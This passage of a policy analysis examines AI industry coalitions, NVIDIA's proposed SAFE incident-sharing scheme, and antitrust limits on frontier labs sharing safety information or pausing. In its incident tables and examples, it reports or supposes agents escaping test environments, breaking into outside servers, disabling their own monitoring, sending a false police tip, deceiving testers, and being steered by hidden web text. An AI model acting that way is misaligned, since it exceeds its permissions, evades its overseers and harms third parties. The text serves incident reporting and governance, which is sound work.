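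Members would also report certain near misses. For example, an agent might try a password on a supplier's server and be rejected. This does no harm, but the same agent might succeed elsewhere. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that near misses would be the most valuable reports because companies never publish them. He also thought ordinary vulnerability disclosure suited agents poorly. An agent may misbehave on one run and not on the next, so there is often no single flaw to identify or fix.

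The US government has since drawn the boundary differently, in voluntary guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency issued in October 2026. The guidance covers incidents that arise while developers train and test advanced agents. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator set. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions were the main cause.

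The table compares the two approaches on three invented cases.

| Event | SAFE draft | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's server | Reportable | Control incident |
| Hidden text on a web page steers an agent into another company's server | Reportable | Not a control incident, though it may be a cybersecurity incident |
| An agent turns off its own monitoring inside the developer's laboratory | Perhaps a near miss | Control incident |

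The third case matters most for loss of control. SAFE's three main categories mostly concern harm to outsiders or to confidential data, so they might not cover an agent that defeated its developer's safeguards without affecting either. Whether SAFE covered such an incident would depend largely on how the final text defined a near miss.

### The deadlines

Accounts of the draft by Axios, Cybersecurity Dive and TinyFish give five deadlines.

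| Deadline | What the member provides | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | A warning | Affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notice of a "credible" exposure of data | Customers |
| Four business days | An initial confidential report | SAFE |
| 30 days | A preliminary factual report, when appropriate | The public |
| 90 days | An update on repairs | Probably SAFE |

Company lawyers will already know some of these periods. US-listed companies have four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding it is material to investors, and EU law generally gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data. A member would often prepare several similar notices at once, which saves some work but makes inconsistencies between them easier to spot.

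The effect of SAFE's deadlines depends heavily on whether they run from an incident or from its discovery. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October, and that the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. A company in Anthropic's position could be close to meeting the deadlines if they ran from discovery, but would have missed the first four if they ran from the incident. Counting from the incident would be unfair to a company that did not know about it, but would give the company a strong reason to check its logs.

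SAFE would search the reports for safeguards that failed repeatedly and recommend better ones. It could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for any organisation to adopt. Adoption would have to remain voluntary under the Linux Foundation's antitrust policy.

Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", which means they would not run SAFE. It is unclear from the phrase whether they could read confidential reports. A company would want to know that before filing, particularly if one of the observers could also fine it.

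### Evidence and confidentiality

After a reportable event, members would have to preserve nine categories of evidence. TinyFish lists prompts, tool calls, permissions, records of human approval and traces of what the agent did among them. Axios also mentions credentials, such as the passwords or keys an agent used.

Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compared this record to an aircraft's flight recorder. In his comparison, the recorder is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and carries out its actions. NVIDIA has some commercial interest in this approach, since it released its own research harness when the alliance launched. But the approach is also practical, as Uber's system for reconstructing what agents did, which is partly open source, handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

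Boitano wants cybersecurity experts to have access to the evidence after an accident, though companies could preserve it without handing it over. A central collection of attack traces and credentials would attract thieves. Members could reduce the danger by cancelling the passwords before sharing anything and keeping the full logs on their own systems, but analysts would then depend on what each company chose to share. TinyFish says one of the draft's main gaps is the lack of an independent body to hold the data.

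Published accounts of the draft do not describe an antitrust clause, so SAFE would presumably rely on the foundation's policy. An honest report on why a new agent escaped could easily reveal product characteristics that the policy bars competitors from discussing. CISA 2015, while it remains in force, may not protect a company's description of its own failed safeguards.

This uncertainty could keep people from reporting. Schnabel and Crane, writing in Just Security, argue that the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact counterparts at other companies about security problems. SAFE could help if analysts who worked for none of the members read the reports and passed on only general findings. Competitors would then learn which safeguard had failed but not whose product it was in.

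### What SAFE takes from aviation

The drafters modelled SAFE on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for pilots and others in US aviation. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed pilot, describes using the system after he clipped the corner of a restricted area because another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction. NASA had no power to punish him and protected his identity, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity for an inadvertent violation.

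SAFE would copy the confidentiality but not the immunity. Axios reports that the draft has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. The alliance could not create one by itself, because only lawmakers, regulators and courts can limit a company's legal exposure.

The flight recorder comparison also mixes two systems. In the United States, accident investigators read flight recorders and do not need the airline's consent to get them. NASA's system collects voluntary reports, mainly about smaller events. Under SAFE, a voluntary body with no power to demand evidence would investigate a break-in at another company, even though such an event would be closer to an accident than to the smaller events NASA's system mainly covers.

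Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security teams have long exchanged information about attackers, but those reports usually describe what a criminal did to the company. A SAFE report would often describe what the company's own agent did to someone else. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when.

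### One incident under the draft

Suppose a software company that belongs to SAFE tests an agent by asking it to break into a simulated booking system. On Friday evening, the agent finds a real password in an old public code repository. It uses the password to enter the live server of a freight firm that is not a member of SAFE, mistaking the server for part of the test, and copies a file of 2,000 customers' addresses. An engineer notices on Monday morning.

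If the deadlines run from discovery, the draft would work roughly as follows.

| When | Who learns | What they learn | The lawyer's main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The freight firm | An agent entered its server, when, and with which password | The notice admits to unauthorised access |
| By Thursday | The 2,000 customers | Somebody may have exposed their addresses | Lawsuits may start before the facts are clear |
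| By Friday | SAFE | A first account of the incident | A court could order its disclosure |
| Within 30 days | The public and other members | The preliminary facts, if the company publishes them | Regulators and competitors will read it |
| Within 90 days | Probably SAFE | What the company has changed | It may suggest that earlier safeguards were poor |

The company and its lawyer should agree about Monday, because the freight firm needs to cancel the password at once and a delay would probably make any later claim worse. They should mostly agree about evidence too, because a US company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant records. The copied file is more awkward because the freight firm may demand that the company delete it, while investigators need proof of what the agent took.

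Thursday's notice fits the case less well. The customers are the freight firm's, and the software company has their contact details only in a file it should not have. It would be sensible for the freight firm to notify them, but SAFE's rules do not bind that firm. The final text would need to specify whether the software company had met its duty by telling the freight firm in time.

The duty to report is most likely to conflict with legal advice over Friday's report. Companies often have their lawyers direct an investigation so that opponents in a lawsuit can't obtain the findings. Giving those findings to SAFE could forfeit that protection, and SAFE's promise of confidentiality would not stop a court from ordering SAFE or its host to produce the report. A cautious lawyer would advise sending nothing, or only the time of the break-in and the name of the affected firm.

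The draft leaves limited room for a lawyer's advice to stay silent. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would respect existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations. If the company had signed an agreement to keep the freight firm's affairs confidential, it could cite that agreement. But legal advice is not an obligation, so the company would still have to file. A company that strongly objected could leave SAFE, since membership is voluntary. It is unclear what would happen to one that stayed and missed the deadline.

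The likely compromise would be a short factual report. It would meet the deadline but give SAFE little to analyse, because it would not explain why the agent mistook a live server for a test or why nothing stopped it.

The company has more freedom over the 30-day report, which is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to the draft quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. A lawyer could almost always find a legal constraint while a lawsuit was possible, so other members might wait months for the details unless SAFE warned them first. The 90-day update is somewhat safer for the company because US courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence, but that rule may not cover an analysis of what originally went wrong.

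If the freight firm had already changed the password and the agent had failed to get in, nobody outside the software company would know. There would be no victim to warn, and the lawyer would see only drawbacks to filing a report. Krell most wants companies to share this kind of near miss, and it is also where immunity would make the most difference.

### What commenters asked to change

Accascina supports SAFE but wants a public institution to have a role in it, much as NASA does in aviation. He proposes that bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations help define incidents and share the lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports. He also wants organisations from more countries in the pilot phase, because the categories will be hard to change once companies depend on them.

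His more specific proposal on publication would keep individual reports confidential and make the lessons public by default. Any exception would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but could not decide alone whether publication was safe. Publishing the lessons would also suit the antitrust policy's rule on offering information to non-members. A safe harbour for reporting companies need not prevent publication, since pilots have both a safe harbour and published lessons.

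One reader, Justin Philip Flores, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of escapes from test environments. He pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray off course without anyone reporting it, while the public learned of several AI incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. This modest benefit would depend on who joins.

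When the alliance launched, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, said he wanted the main frontier developers to take part in it and the industry to agree on who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. Neither has happened yet. Without agreed liability rules, a company cannot easily estimate how much an honest incident report might cost it.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends changes to the law instead. These would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, require independent investigations of serious cases, and test safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. California officials had said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, so a voluntary exchange could cover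 incidents that companies are not required to report.

### Status in December 2026

SAFE remains a proposal. In September, the alliance's website still presented it as the current request for comments. The alliance does not appear to have adopted a final text, set a launch date, opened a way to file reports or published a response to the comments.

Even a finished SAFE would miss much of what prompted it. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened during their own tests, so they held most of the evidence, and neither is a member. A bank or software company in SAFE could report what a Claude or GPT agent did on its systems, but it would not know about an escape during the developer's own tests.

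The federal government may start collecting incident reports from those laboratories before SAFE does. In October, the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Federal guidance published the next day also set up channels for reporting near misses. SAFE could still help by turning reports into public tests and settings, and by accepting reports from companies that would rather not go to a government agency first. But if developers have to report to the government, their lawyers will ask what they gain by also reporting to a group that includes their competitors.

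## Frontier-risk tasks tested against the hosts' rules

The table compares the six coalitions on the points that matter most for frontier AI risk. The last column covers only Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Coalition | Who can join | Who votes | What is public | Can it hold secrets? | Leading labs involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF | Any company that pays; working groups are open to all | Mostly Premier members on the board; contributors elect most of the technical council | Tools, courses and working groups, but not board meetings | Its planned response team never started | Google and Microsoft; Anthropic and OpenAI have given money |
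| AI Alliance | Invited organisations; its trade association takes applications | Two small boards, one with no listed members | Code and guides | No published procedure | Meta |
| CoSAI | Anyone may contribute; sponsors pay | One vote per sponsor that takes a seat, plus one for the technical committee | Nearly everything, under OASIS rules | No | All five |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Any company that pays, but the top tier is full | Platinum members, apparently with eight of nine votes | Technical Committee meetings, but apparently not the charter | No published procedure | All except Meta |
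| Akrites | Companies that pay and lend engineers | Not published | Fixes and final advisories | Yes, until a fix is ready | All except Meta |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Companies that enrol through the Linux Foundation | Not published | Tools and draft proposals | Only if members adopt SAFE | Microsoft |

Labs worried about severe harm might want to publish a security standard together, warn each other about a dangerous discovery, compare unreleased models, or agree to slow down. The hosts' rules suit the first task well but the other three much less.

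### A security standard for model weights

Suppose several labs want to publish requirements for protecting model weights from theft, such as limits on who may copy them and how quickly data can leave the servers that hold them. The Linux Foundation allows such a standard if it is voluntary, outsiders can comment on the drafts, and the text contains nothing confidential. CoSAI's scope already includes model theft, so its sponsors could put the work on the OASIS standards track without a new charter.

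Because of the ban on confidential material, the group might have to require a limit on outgoing data without describing the intrusion that prompted it. Outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the limit was worth the expense.

Antitrust law is fairly permissive toward this task. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes open technical standards among the forms of cooperation that could raise the industry's minimum level of safety. One of the unnamed experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November thought a standards body might handle safety concerns within existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

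A standard for protecting model weights could easily go wrong by requiring every developer to keep its weights secret. The open models that many AI Alliance members depend on would then fail it. The standard should apply only to developers that have already chosen to keep their weights private, and it should describe the protection a lab needs without prescribing equipment that only the largest labs can afford.

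The labs would also have to avoid agreeing on how to pay for the extra security. Felstead's examples are labs setting a minimum price for their safest models, or promising not to undercut each other so that they can all afford safety research. Courts would probably treat either agreement as price fixing, whatever the motive. The group can divide the drafting work, but dividing the market is as risky as fixing prices, for example if one lab served businesses and another served consumers to avoid duplicating work.

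The main weakness of an open standard is that nobody has to follow it. A lab could help write the requirements and then ignore them. But customers could each require compliance in their own contracts, or a government could make the standard mandatory.

### A dangerous finding with no fix

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, working separately on tests of unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms that help keep the internet secure. The mathematics itself is at fault, so a software patch cannot remove the weaknesses, and users have to switch to other algorithms. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public and said the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected.

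The two labs told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, and their critical systems sooner.

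CoSAI could not have handled these findings in the same way. OASIS would have made anything the researchers contributed public immediately, and would have been unlikely to remove it later. The fourteen days' notice required before a vote on a release is also suitable only when early exposure does no harm, since an attack would have been public for at least two weeks before CoSAI's board voted on whether to publish it.

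CoSAI's charter would probably rule out the work anyway. A broken cipher is not a risk specific to AI systems, and a model's ability to help make biological weapons probably falls under the charter's exclusion of content safety.

Akrites is better suited to keeping secrets, but it keeps a flaw private while someone prepares a fix and aims to publish within 90 days, and replacing an algorithm across the internet takes years. The Linux Foundation's rule on offering important information to non-members would be another difficulty. SAFE, as drafted, would collect reports of what agents did, so it would cover neither kind of discovery.

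Biological findings are harder still. Suppose a lab learns that its model gives *biological uplift*, meaning it helps someone make a weapon they could not have made otherwise. Other labs need enough detail to test their own models and block the same requests. That detail is of little use to the public but could greatly help someone planning an attack. Human biology also can't be replaced the way a bank can replace a weak algorithm.

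Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle here than the hosts' publicity rules. While CISA 2015 remains in force, its antitrust exemption probably covers an exchange about a broken cipher but probably not one about biology. A warning about biological uplift contains no prices or launch dates, which limits the antitrust risk even without an exemption. The warning could still reveal what an unreleased model can do, so an intermediary might share the test without naming the lab.

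The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill to remove the remaining doubt. According to Felstead, the May 2025 draft would exempt exchanges of information about a "frontier model risk" if they were meant to prevent, investigate or mitigate it. The Department of Justice and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead thinks the proposal has considerable merit.

Some facts in the cryptography case favour publication. Two labs found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others will too, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Cryptographers trust an algorithm partly because many people have publicly tried to break it, and they cannot check an attack without seeing the method. The joint statement does not name the affected algorithms, so a company that cannot replace everything at once does not know what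 to replace first.

The case for withholding the methods still seems stronger for now. Publication would help attackers against everyone who had not switched to the post-quantum standards, and even the two labs that made the discoveries need months to finish switching. Users can protect themselves by switching, without knowing how the attack works. CoSAI could help openly, for example by publishing guidance on new signatures for model files. The case for secrecy should weaken as more systems switch.

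That compromise works less well for biology. A lab could warn other developers, and perhaps companies that make DNA to order, but it has no simple instruction to give the public. There is also no obvious date after which the details would be safe to publish.

### Release plans and safety tests before launch

The Linux Foundation's list of prohibited subjects appears to cover launch schedules and safety results for unreleased models. The OASIS guidelines are less specific about test results. But a lab that posted its results on CoSAI's tools would make them public, which few labs would do before a launch.

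Antitrust law leaves competitors more room to share test results than release dates. Felstead warns that sharing release dates or pricing plans could help rivals coordinate without a formal agreement. Safety researchers rarely need a competitor's exact launch date, but they may well need to know that a certain kind of training produced a model that deceives its testers.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. The labs may also have wanted to protect trade secrets. Either way, testing a model after its release finds problems when customers are already using it.

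The NCRPA could support a deeper exchange. Felstead thinks it would probably cover labs that share benchmarks or jointly design red-teaming protocols (methods for deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). But the Act's protection against automatic illegality covers people "making or performing a contract", so two safety teams that simply call each other may not qualify. The labs would be legally safer if they first signed an agreement that defined the tests and excluded marketing plans.

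An independent evaluator could reduce the risk further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to the idea whether or not others followed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

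An evaluator that worked at several labs could warn all of them about a shared danger without revealing whose model had failed. It would also know several companies' launch plans, so it would need strict rules against passing them on. If it passed those plans between competitors, the labs could face the same legal trouble as if they had shared them directly.

### A common limit on training or deployment

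Labs cannot safely negotiate a joint slowdown under either host's rules. The Linux Foundation's policy prohibits even discussing one, and a binding limit on training is well outside CoSAI's purpose.

Felstead analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The antitrust risk depends on what makes the other developers pause.

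| Version | What makes the labs pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the labs | High; a court could find it illegal outright |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab's separate contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None from obeying it |

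Under the auditor version, one lab's failed test would still restrict another lab's output. Felstead sees a possible defence in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football. The Supreme Court did not automatically condemn the restrictions, because sports teams must agree on some rules before they can offer games. The comparison is rather weak for AI, since labs already sell models without agreeing on when to pause.

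A voluntary pause is legally the safest kind, but it may achieve little. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training, and no lab paused. Each had reason to doubt that the others would stop. A credible pause would need firm commitments, checks on compliance and consequences for cheating, but these would also help a plaintiff prove that the competing labs had an agreement.

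An unusual promise in OpenAI's charter raises the same problem. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. The two companies would then have an agreement that removed a competitor from the market. No one can judge the risk precisely because the charter is too vague about when this would happen.

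### The lawsuit and the proposed waiver

In an essay published on September 12, Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed how badly a more capable system might behave. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and acknowledged that some of this would need government support.

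OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed his proposals the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers want to represent paying users nationwide. They argue that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

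The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, because courts do not treat similar behaviour by a few large competitors as a violation in itself. Public endorsements on the same day are better evidence than similar behaviour alone, but the plaintiffs would still need to show what the four companies had agreed to do. A company may ask the government for rules that would slow the whole industry. The plaintiffs do not object to that, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

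Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem, writing that the government need not join the labs' discussions but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption to begin. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because some safety work is probably lawful already. But a waiver for conversations would mainly help labs compare test results, and it would not clearly protect a limit on training that the labs agreed to in those conversations.

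Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The Trump administration called the exemption request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Either the companies have asked for more than the narrow exemption in Amodei's essay, or people disagree about what counts as narrow.

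Other critics have similar doubts. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage, which is a good reason to let someone other than the leader set the terms, though it does not prove that the danger is invented.

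### Guidance, exemption or law

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred guidance to an exemption. Several thought that courts could already tell useful cooperation from a cartel, and that the agencies could help by answering specific questions promptly. One feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, while agencies could change their guidance more easily. The same expert objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all, because agencies might then have to consider excusing restraints on competition for many other social goals. An expert who doubted the labs' incentives wanted direct regulation of AI instead.

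Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing antitrust law leaves labs more room to coordinate than the waiver debate suggests. This is probably right for standards, warnings and carefully designed tests. Labs could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter before starting. The department might reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggests that labs may not have asked because, if the department declined to say, they would have drawn attention to themselves and learned nothing.

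Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention. Neither a letter nor new guidelines would stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who brought the September lawsuit, from suing. This is a serious gap for a joint slowdown, because the companies could face years of litigation and triple damages even if the federal government approved.

Felstead has proposed a narrower change, in which Congress could amend the NCRPA to allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, if the process was transparent, temporary and open to review. These conditions would make it harder for labs to use safety as a pretext for protecting their profits. Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and give those companies an antitrust defence. Nobody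 has shown that this would suit a limit on AI training.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. No such exemption appears to have become law.

The cleanest solution is a law that imposes the limit directly because, as Felstead explains, companies obeying a legal requirement are not conspiring with one another. Amodei moved toward this in November, when he outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, though he still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Legislation would also address part of Karpf's objection, since elected officials would set the limit, although the labs would no doubt lobby over it.

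### Open host or closed body

Open hosts have a better claim to legitimacy than a private group of leading labs, because people affected by a CoSAI standard can read the draft, object to it and see who wrote it. Open hosts also reach more of the industry. The Agentic AI Foundation's members include Alibaba and Huawei, which matters because any serious limit on AI development would need companies in several countries to take part. Openness also lowers the risk of a cartel, because competitors are unlikely to fix prices in public discussions.

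The best reply is that an open meeting exposes only what people bring to it. Companies can discuss prices somewhere else, as the lysine makers did. A lab with dangerous information will not contribute it, so the open body may publish good advice on ordinary security but never learn of the most serious risks. In a recent example, the two labs' joint cryptography statement mentions only their work with the government, although both labs sponsor CoSAI and helped found Akrites.

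The Frontier Model Forum is the main closed alternative. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that its members signed in March 2025. The six participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
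- threats, including attempts to steal or tamper with models
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action by the model

Launch schedules are not on the list. The agreement lets recipients use the information only for specified safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards. This gives a lab some assurance that a rival will not use its warning to build a better product. An OASIS project could not impose this restriction, because all its permitted licences allow any use.

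The Forum reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples. Felstead found very few public details about how the exchange works. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether members keep to their limits. Antitrust authorities watch private meetings between market leaders most closely. SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs do not take part, so a warning might not reach a developer whose model has the same dangerous ability.

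The Forum's best answer is that people share less with a group they trust less. It plans to add other frontier developers and is exploring exchanges with governments. Each addition would help warnings reach more of the people who need them, but would also make leaks more likely.

A lab that briefs officials also avoids exchanging secrets with a competitor, and officials can order their own agencies to act. In the cryptography case, the government could call for a faster move to the new standards without explaining the attack. But a government might also use an unpublished weakness to spy on others before they switch, and users abroad have no say in that decision. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will hold back if a voluntary warning can trigger a formal reporting duty, so officials would need to keep voluntary warnings separate from formal reports.

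A closed body or a government channel seems clearly better than an open host for handling a finding with no fix, but neither is a good substitute for public comment on a standard that thousands of companies may have to follow.

### An open host with a confidential arm

Labs could develop standards at an open host and send dangerous findings to a separate confidential body. At OASIS, CoSAI cannot conduct official business in private, so the confidential body would need its own legal entity, contracts and staff. The Frontier Model Forum could be that body, and under CoSAI's charter the two groups are already expected to work together. The Linux Foundation could more easily host both bodies, as it does with OpenSSF and Akrites, but it would need to decide how its rule on non-members applies to information that is dangerous to share.

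Suppose a lab finds a way to extract model weights from a widely used type of server, and the manufacturer cannot fix the flaw without replacing the hardware. The lab tells the confidential arm, which checks the result and warns the manufacturer, the affected cloud providers and the relevant government agency. It chooses recipients who can reduce the danger, whether or not they pay dues. The open host then drafts a requirement to isolate those servers from the internet. This protects even people who have never seen the attack. Every six months, the confidential arm reviews whether the method still needs to be secret.

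Under this arrangement, the open host's members would have to judge an expensive requirement without knowing the full reason for it. A company that sold a competing server could push for the requirement and claim that the evidence was too dangerous to show. An independent evaluator with access to the evidence should therefore confirm publicly that the danger is real and that the requirement addresses it. Members would still have to trust the evaluator, but that is better than trusting a competitor.

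The same engineers would probably take part in both arms, as they already do in CoSAI and OpenSSF. They would need clear rules on what they could repeat, and the confidential arm would need a lawyer to keep launch dates and business plans out of its discussions. Even then, the labs could not use that arm to agree on a training limit, because a second legal entity does not change what competitors have agreed to do.
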